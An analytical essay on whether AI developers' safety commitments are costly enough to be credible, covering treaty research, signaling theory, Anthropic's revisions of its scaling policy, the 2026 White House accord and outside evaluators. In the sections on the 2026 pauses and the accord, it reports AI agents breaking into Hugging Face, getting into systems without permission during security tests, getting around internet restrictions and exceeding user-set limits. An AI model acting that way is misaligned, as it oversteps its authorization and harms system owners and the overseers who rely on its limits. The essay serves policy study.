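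The START treaty is harder to fit into this argument. It cut the warheads it covered by 40% without any provision for enforcement, which looks deep. Downs and his co-authors replied that the comparison had become unreliable, because the Soviet government whose behaviour supplied the baseline no longer existed. This is a reasonable point, but it shows how much the argument depends on what the parties would have done without a treaty, which nobody can measure. Someone determined to call every successful treaty shallow could always claim that the parties would have done the same anyway.

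Oil tanker operators complied with a pollution rule even though it was expensive. Earlier international rules, from 1954 to 1978, limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which reduced the cargo they could hold. Almost all tankers complied, because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. An inspector can check whether a ship has separate tanks much more easily than whether it discharges oil at night in mid-ocean. An AI rule that requires a company to install something may likewise be easier to enforce than one about its day-to-day behavior.

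### Fifty environmental treaties

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a test of whether deeper agreements have stronger enforcement. Downs and his colleagues read fifty multilateral environmental agreements, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too ambiguous to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a procedure for imposing one, or enforcement through domestic law.

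Each agreement received one score for enforcement and another for depth. The correlation between the two was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In that sample, agreements that went with larger changes in behaviour also tended to have stronger enforcement.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The team scored depth by comparing what states did when an agreement was created with published accounts of its later effects. The scores therefore reflect how much behaviour changed, but the question for an adopter is how much change the agreement required. States that were already reducing their pollution would make an agreement look deeper than it was. The sample also left out treaties that the United States hadn't signed, some of which it may have found too demanding. Downs himself called the depth score crude and advised readers to treat the data with "a healthy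 dose of skepticism".

The correlation also doesn't mean that every unenforced rule is empty. Some agreements, such as a common procedure for transferring money between banks, need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might be similar. But a company that promises to delay a profitable model has an obvious reason to break its promise, so if there is no penalty for doing so, we should suspect that the promise is shallow.

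### Do treaties change their members or select them?

States' behavior before and after signing is easier to see at the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions, after she controlled for other differences between states.

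von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the commitment had caused this or had only selected states that were going to behave well. She used Simmons's data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. During those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. This isn't surprising, because the IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. After adjusting for unmeasured differences, such as how much a government valued liberal economic policy, she concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain.

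Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a commitment is embarrassing, only governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the embarrassment will help hold them to it when a crisis comes. They also showed that much of the gap between her estimate and the original came from other statistical choices, such as how she accounted for the time since a state's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original one. In that comparison, restrictions in the four years before signing fell only from 70.5% to 65.9%.

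I don't think either side settled the size of the effect, because the estimate varies so much with the method. Simmons and Hopkins also pointed out that governments may have removed their restrictions early because they were planning to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the removal. An AI developer that starts paying for outside tests six months before it signs a pledge might have done so anyway, or it might have been preparing for the pledge. Comparing its conduct the day before signing with the day after would miss any effect the pledge had earlier.

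### Who sets the threshold, who judges and who amends

A developer that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it after adopting it. How much the framework demands therefore depends on who controls the thresholds that trigger a safeguard, the judgement of whether a model has crossed them, and the text itself.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, leaves all three mainly to the company. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons probably related to automation. In July the company clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress is no faster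 than before. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. That aim is sensible, but the change also excludes a case that some readers would have counted.

Anthropic writes that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what follows for training and release. If the decision rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, must also approve it. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time. An annual outside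 check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures and expressly excludes whether the results were good.

The Board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

The promises to delay a model are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

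| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
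| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific | No |

I added the last row, which covers the situation people worry about most and is missing from the appendix. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix, but it could have done that without any policy. The promise to delay when it is ahead seems to demand more, because a company could otherwise use its lead to make money. But that commitment ends when Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

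Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Under that framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if every relevant developer provided similar protection.

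A reasonable argument for these clauses is that locking down one developer's model may prevent little harm if another developer sells an equally dangerous one to anybody. But the clauses also limit what a rule can demand to roughly what the least careful competitor will tolerate. Signing such a rule is therefore little evidence that a company would accept a serious loss for safety.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

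In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic later said this applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

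Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened many of the details. Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin in its tests, because its methods couldn't measure such a margin reliably. It turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

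In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added new thresholds and ended a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft. Anthropic argued that the risks came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model rather than from a few insiders stealing it. Eight days after the change, it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model for the first time. The argument about insiders may be right, but the timing is what you would expect if the company had found the old standard hard to meet.

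On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, reported that the company had dropped its pause commitment and moved some future safeguards, such as security designed to withstand the most capable state hackers, into its recommendations for industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding safety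 goals that it grades itself on. GovAI described its initial reaction as "rather negative", but stressed that Anthropic wasn't lowering any of its existing safeguards.

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as the reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

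Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had also written the Carnegie Endowment primer arguing for if-then commitments. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

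A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that if the commitment had always depended on what other companies did, the policy could have said so directly. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

Four more versions have followed. The April revisions clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes the policy stricter. In May the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose that it has removed something from a public report, but lets it show the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

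### What the dropped pledge shows

Someone who cited the 2023 pledge as evidence of Anthropic's seriousness has to interpret its removal. The pledge might have been demanding, it might have been insincere, or circumstances might have changed.

I think there is good evidence that keeping the promise would have been demanding. A company has little reason to withdraw a promise that requires nothing of it, and Anthropic itself said that keeping this one could have meant falling behind. It kept the safeguards it had already built and withdrew obligations it hadn't yet had to meet. The ASL-3 protections did demand something of the company, so their survival doesn't show that they were shallow. But this is the selection that Downs and his co-authors described, except that here a company chose its own rules repeatedly over several years, instead of a state choosing once.

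This doesn't make the 2023 adoption good evidence that Anthropic was willing to bear the cost, because it could amend the pledge. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales, and rewriting the pledge would cost it $300 million in lost trust. If there is a 20% chance that the pledge will ever call for a pause, an observer might put the expected cost of signing at $400 million. But a developer that cares only about money would rewrite the pledge instead of pausing, so its expected cost is $60 million. Some people at Anthropic presumably cared about things other than money, but outsiders couldn't tell how much.

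The timing tells us little about whether the pledge was insincere, because a company that never meant to keep it would have dropped it when it was about to become inconvenient, but so would a company that meant it and then changed its mind. The warning that Karnofsky mentions is evidence that Anthropic didn't conceal its freedom to revise the pledge. It is a weak defence against the charge that the company benefited from people thinking the promise was firmer than it was, which he more or less concedes. He had argued for the change for a year, which suggests that there was real disagreement inside the company and that some people there took the promise seriously.

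The argument from changed circumstances is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that some of them might be careless. However, its estimate of how likely other developers and governments were to adopt similar rules could have changed. If it had expected its example to spread and this didn't happen, it would have had good reason to reconsider. But then the original pledge depended on what others did, and Anthropic should have made that condition much more prominent.

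### The case for conditional commitments

A strong argument for conditional rules, made in the Carnegie primer, is that people with opposite forecasts can accept the same rule. Suppose one executive sees a 2% chance that a model will soon cross a threshold, and another sees a 50% chance. If a pause would cost $2 billion, the first expects the rule to cost $40 million and the second expects $1 billion. The first executive's signature shows very little, since she thinks she is agreeing to almost nothing. But the rule can still be worth having, because it will apply to her company if she is wrong.

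A conditional commitment only works if it is still in force when its threshold is reached. An executive who doubts the threshold will be reached can easily sign a framework her own company wrote, then rewrite it once she learns she was wrong, which is when the rule starts to matter. If the same rule is in a law, she needs a legislature to agree to change it. Conditional commitments are therefore much better as laws than as company policies, even though companies adopt them more easily.

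Company policies can still try rules out for lawmakers, as the primer said. Anthropic's experience suggests that a law requiring full tests every three months might produce hurried tests, and that one requiring a sixfold safety margin would have depended on a measurement that Anthropic's testers didn't know how to make. Anthropic says it intended the policy partly as an example for other companies, and SB 53 has since made such policies compulsory for large developers in California. The company also credits the policy with forcing different teams to get safety work done, which is plausible, though this is its own account.

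Critics complained from the start that the policies were underspecified. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, who founded the French organisation SaferAI, argued that Anthropic's policy didn't define how likely or severe a catastrophe had to be before the company would consider the risk unacceptable. Without such figures, two people could apply the policy to the same test results and disagree about whether to stop.

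The later versions did little to address this objection, and in some respects they made the problem worse. Several numbers in the first version proved unworkable, and Anthropic replaced them with general standards. It now recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, and it admits that people may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. I agree, but until then each developer decides whether its own argument is strong.

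Defenders are right that companies have learned how to run these procedures and that lawmakers can use what they learned. But critics are also right that a workable procedure can leave a company free to do what it was already going to do. A legislator who copies a framework should copy the parts that have had some use, then specify the threshold, who judges compliance, and the penalty, decisions that companies have mostly kept for themselves.

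### A test of depth

A reader can check whether adopting a rule demanded anything by looking at what the adopter stopped, delayed or spent because of it.

Of the two invented companies that signed the testing pledge, Orrin can easily show what the pledge changed, because it has the laboratory's bill and held back a finished model for weeks. Halden has nothing to show if it was already paying for such tests. A real delay, like the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, is better evidence of change than a new policy document, unless the company would have stopped anyway to fix a fault.

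A rule that has required nothing of a company so far may be conditional and not yet triggered. In that case, the reader can look for preparations that make sense only if the company expects to keep the rule. For example, a developer that has promised to protect its model weights before reaching some threshold should be hiring security staff and isolating machines well before then. But such spending may have other motives, since a company would pay for much of that security anyway to keep competitors from stealing its work.

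The hardest part is knowing what the company would have done without the pledge. Its budget from before it signed is a reasonable starting point, but a company may have increased spending early because it expected the pledge. If Halden's emails show that it bought its first tests after a minister told it to expect the pledge, then the pledge changed the company's conduct before it signed.

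## Costly signals and cheap talk

When a rule makes a company stop, delay or spend something, outsiders can learn from what it gave up. How much they learn depends on whether a less sincere company would have given up as much. A costly signal is an act that is informative because an insincere party would lose too much by copying it. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, such as a chief executive telling a reporter that safety comes first. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when people should believe each.

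### When only careful companies sign

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) examines why employers pay graduates more. In his simplest model, education teaches nothing useful, but employers can still use a degree to identify productive people, because studying is easier for them and a long enough course deters everyone else. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a paper on how employers and investors screen candidates, relies on the same condition, that a signal is credible to the extent that candidates differ in the knowledge and effort they need to produce it.

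Suppose two developers are considering a pledge to let outside investigators in and let them publish whatever they find. The careful developer expects this to cost $40 million, mostly in staff time. The careless one expects it to cost $150 million, because the investigators would find faults and it would have to delay a model to fix them. Both would gain the same amount from customers' trust by signing.

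| What a signature is worth | Careful developer (cost $40 million) | Careless developer (cost $150 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | refuses | refuses |
| $100 million | signs | refuses |
| $200 million | signs | signs |

When a signature is worth $100 million, the two developers behave differently, so an observer can tell which one is careful. Economists call this separating. When the signature is worth $30 million or $200 million, the developers behave alike and the observer can't tell, which is called pooling.

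How much a pledge costs matters less than people tend to assume, because a pledge separates careful developers from careless ones by costing them different amounts. If a signature were worth $100 million to either developer and the pledge were to give $90 million to safety research, both would sign, and the gift would show only that they could afford it. If the pledge instead cost the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $150 million, only the careful one would sign, so its signature would show that it was careful even though it had paid only $1 million.

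Separation is usually partial, because real companies don't come in two types. If every careful developer signs and a quarter of careless ones do, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an observer who began with even odds should be 80% confident that a signatory is careful. If nearly all the careless ones sign too, the ratio falls almost to 1. Companies may still feel they have to sign, because customers would notice any that refused and assume the worst about them.

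A signal can also become less informative over time. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* is about how generative AI makes it much easier to produce the material that employers use to judge applicants. Safety frameworks have a similar problem. In 2023 a company had to work out its own, but it can now adapt a dozen published examples, perhaps using its own chatbot. Publishing a framework therefore distinguishes companies from one another less than it used to.

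### What free statements can still convey

Cheap talk can be informative too. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that how informative it can be depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every level equally likely. A government wants to set safeguards whose strictness matches the danger, but the company wants them 10 points looser. If the government believed the company's report, the company would report a number 10 points too low. The government would expect this and add 10, the company would then subtract 20, and so on, so the company can't credibly report an exact level.

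A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is above or below 70. The government would then set safeguards at the average for that range, which is 85 for "above" and 35 for "below". The company wants safeguards 10 points looser than the government does, so if its model is at 80 it would like 70. That is closer to 85 than to 35, so it tells the truth. If its model is at exactly 70, it would like 60, which is equally far from both, so 70 is the cutoff at which companies on either side report honestly. If the company wanted safeguards 25 or more points looser than the government did, the government could learn nothing from its reports.

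The dividing line of 70 is well above the middle of the scale, so an admission of danger is more precise than a reassurance. "Above 70" narrows the range to 30 points, while "below 70" could mean anything from harmless to quite dangerous. A developer that says its new model might help someone build a weapon therefore tells the government more than a developer that says its model is fine.

The admission deserves less weight if, as with the 2023 extinction statement, the developer might also be trying to impress investors.

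Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies' explicit commitments to behave ethically signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave that way. That seems right for a promise to delay a profitable model, since the company's interests and the public's are far apart. But it is too strong when the two sides' interests overlap. If one developer warns another that hackers are exploiting a flaw in software they both use, the warning costs nothing, yet the other has good reason to believe it.

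Rosenstock also identifies a dilemma in designing pledges. Companies can send cheap signals without changing much of what they do, but costly ones may make it impossible to compete. The developers most willing to send a very costly signal may therefore be the ones that fall behind.

### Four mechanisms

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report applies ideas from the study of war and diplomacy to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender will suffer a loss if it fails to keep its promise or carry out its threat. It describes four mechanisms, shown here with its examples and a way an insincere company could imitate each.

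| Mechanism | When the company pays | Example | How to imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test models | Promise, then rewrite the promise |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building a large testing facility | Build it, then ignore the results |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Start, then stop when the publicity fades |
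| Reducible costs | At the start, with some recovered later | Investing in models that people can interpret | Do it for the commercial return |

Tying hands fits Spence's condition best. A company that doesn't mean to keep a promise is more likely to break it, so it expects to be penalized more often. But the penalty has to be large enough to matter. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause tied its hands, but the penalty for withdrawing it was some loss of trust.

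Sunk costs don't meet the condition by themselves. A testing facility costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same to build, and once it is built, neither has any new reason to act on its results. Building the facility is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company expects to get more use out of it. Reducible costs are weak evidence when the company can recover most of the money, because it would have made the investment anyway. Research on interpreting models, for example, helps engineers find bugs as well as dangers.

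Installment costs are harder to fake for long, because the company has to keep paying them and outsiders may notice if it stops. But they take years to become convincing.

### Anthropic's delay of Claude

The third case study in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* compared two private companies that build language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which, in the report's view, spurred other companies to cut corners. Anthropic had trained its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, but didn't release it to the public until March 2023, when similar products were available. *Decoding Intentions* classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, and argued that paying it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It judged OpenAI's own signal, a system card describing the risks of GPT-4, to be less successful.

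Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper criticised his company while praising a rival. Toner defended it as academic work. She was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman that November, and he returned within days. Some of the paper's defenders point out that it was written to help policymakers interpret companies and didn't tell companies how to behave.

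The comparison has a weakness unrelated to Toner's position. A sacrifice is evidence of how much the company expected to lose when it made the decision. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone foresaw that a chatbot would attract tens of millions of users within weeks. Anthropic may have expected to lose a modest amount, and the delay looks very expensive now mainly because ChatGPT did so well. Outsiders also couldn't observe the delay as it happened. They learned of it largely from Anthropic, and a company has an interest in describing a late product as a responsible one.

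Even if delaying Claude was a sincere sacrifice, it was weak evidence about Anthropic's later conduct. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. The post objects that Anthropic later released what it described as frontier models, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The post's author is hostile to Anthropic, and the dispute is partly over what the leaders said in private, but someone who read the delay as a lasting policy would have been wrong.

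### Expensive and useless

Even a company that pays heavily for a rule it believes in can be mistaken about what the rule does.

For example, after a spying scare at Los Alamos in 1999, Congress and the Department of Energy introduced lie-detector tests for staff at American nuclear laboratories who had access to sensitive secrets. The tests cost money and angered scientists whom the laboratories badly wanted to keep, so they weren't an empty gesture. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the tests weren't accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. The officials were sincere about stopping spies, but the method they adopted didn't work well.

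A frontier developer could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it employs 500 biologists, at $200,000 a year each, to review every suspicious biology question that users ask. That $100 million a year is good evidence that the developer worries about biological weapons. But if a rival gives away a model that answers the same questions, the reviewers may prevent nothing.

The spending is some evidence in the rule's favour, because people usually look harder at expensive things before buying them. But a company that has paid a lot may also be reluctant to admit that it wasted its money.

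### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to:

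1. implement "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and to ensure that they don't hack into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and seeing that problems are fixed.

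Complying with the accord is cheap by the industry's standards. If a company assigned thirty engineers at $1 million a year each and paid an auditor $20 million, it would spend $50 million a year. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Some signatories were already doing part of the work. METR, for example, had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The accord would become expensive if an auditor found a serious fault and the company had to hold back a model to repair it. But the company chooses the auditor, and The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text does not set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test or designate a federal agency to supervise compliance.

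All six companies signed, which looks like pooling. An executive who had come to the White House for a signing ceremony would have found it awkward to refuse, and the text was vague enough that a careless company could sign without much fear. The signatures therefore don't help rank the companies.

Incidents and the prospect of regulation also pushed the companies towards signing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The accord followed a run of AI security incidents, including a break-in in July by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that wanted to avoid a law would have signed whether or not it cared about safety.

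The accord has no penalties of its own, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce the companies' promises because they were made in public. The FTC polices deceptive business practices and has treated broken promises in privacy policies as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports the argument that the FTC could likewise punish developers who fail to live up to the accord. The companies say in the accord that they want to build trust with customers and the public, which makes it harder for them to claim that nobody was supposed to rely on it.

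The FTC would face several obstacles. It would have to show that a company's controls weren't "robust", a word the accord doesn't define. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it gets an order against the company and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. The president who signed the accord also appoints the commissioners. Duball reports that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

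So the FTC could probably act, but a company might reasonably doubt that it would. If a company saw a 2% chance of eventually paying $500 million, its expected loss would be $10 million, which is too little to deter a developer in a close race. The Cato Institute also worries that, because the accord doesn't say what the government may do, officials could punish companies they dislike with little justification. That would give companies good reason to stay friendly with the White House, but not necessarily to be careful with their models.

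The accord became somewhat easier to check in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor, but it will take longer to find out whether the auditor is any good.

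### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more informative because some companies refused to sign it. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security explain how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework, report on each model before release, report serious incidents and, in most cases, use outside evaluators.

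The European Commission's August 2025 list had about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, including the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. No Chinese developer was on the list.

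Signing was less of a burden than it appeared, because the AI Act binds companies that sell these models in Europe whether they sign or not. A company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission also offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The added burden of signing was therefore the difference between following the code and complying with the law another way, and for a company that already had a safety framework, signing may have been easier. Nor did signing mean endorsing the law. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe, and Mistral signed within days of joining other European companies in asking for a delay to the Act.

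xAI's partial signature is the most useful of the set. The same company judged two chapters at the same time and took the safety one, which suggests that it found the safety rules easier to live with than the copyright rules. If so, the companies separated mainly over copyright, and a reader looking for the developers that care about safety won't find them by comparing the list of signatories with the list of refusals.

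Meta's behaviour is harder to interpret. It refused the European code and fourteen months later signed the White House accord, which also asks for internal controls and outside assessment. Meta may have preferred the accord because no regulator enforces it. Under the European rules, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since August 2026. But the accord also has no copyright rules, and a summer of incidents had given Meta new reasons to worry, so the two decisions don't prove that it was avoiding enforcement.

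The Commission's AI Office can check compliance with the code by demanding documents and testing models, whereas the accord has no such checker. As with the accord, much of the code's adoption is due to outside pressure, in this case a law already in force.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. A pause is costly because staff and computers sit idle or move to less valuable work while competitors carry on.

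After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had found three cases in which its Claude models got into real systems without permission during security tests. The Signal, a newsletter, reported that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Anthropic restarted most of its training with a new monitoring system.

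These pauses cost something, but a company that cared only about money might have paused too. Its agents had just broken into other people's computers, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a new law. If 95% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would pause after such an incident, a pause has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of sincerity. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the pauses, because the companies reported them themselves.

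We might learn more from the length and breadth of a pause. A company that wants only to limit its liability will stop the faulty system and restart it once its lawyers are satisfied, while one that thinks the fault may be widespread will also stop related systems that haven't failed yet. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. That is broader than fixing the one run, although only OpenAI knows how strictly it applied the pause.

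Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users set. The public can verify that OpenAI didn't release the model, and shelving a flagship product is expensive. But customers don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so ordinary quality control could explain the decision. The decision also came a few weeks after a public scandal, so it's hard to say what OpenAI would have done without one.

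This news also reached the public through a newspaper. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, and an unintended one can be better evidence because the company didn't choose it to impress anyone. The advantage is modest, since companies sometimes leak flattering stories on purpose.

An earlier decision by Anthropic is probably stronger evidence of sincerity than any of the summer's pauses. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. No public scandal had forced it to do this. The decision did bring Anthropic publicity and grateful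 partners, and a company without enough computers to serve everyone gives up less by restricting a model. Restricting the model therefore cost Anthropic less than it might seem, but it still lost some sales.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to verify whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to do this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The companies have since carried out their promises differently, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

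The proposal addressed a real gap in external testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, so they couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone.

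In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part of the arrangement.

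| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list |
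| Publishing | Anthropic can't block a report, but can ask to remove narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Critics concluded that OpenAI had fallen short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors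 and was glad the work was happening, but wrote that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

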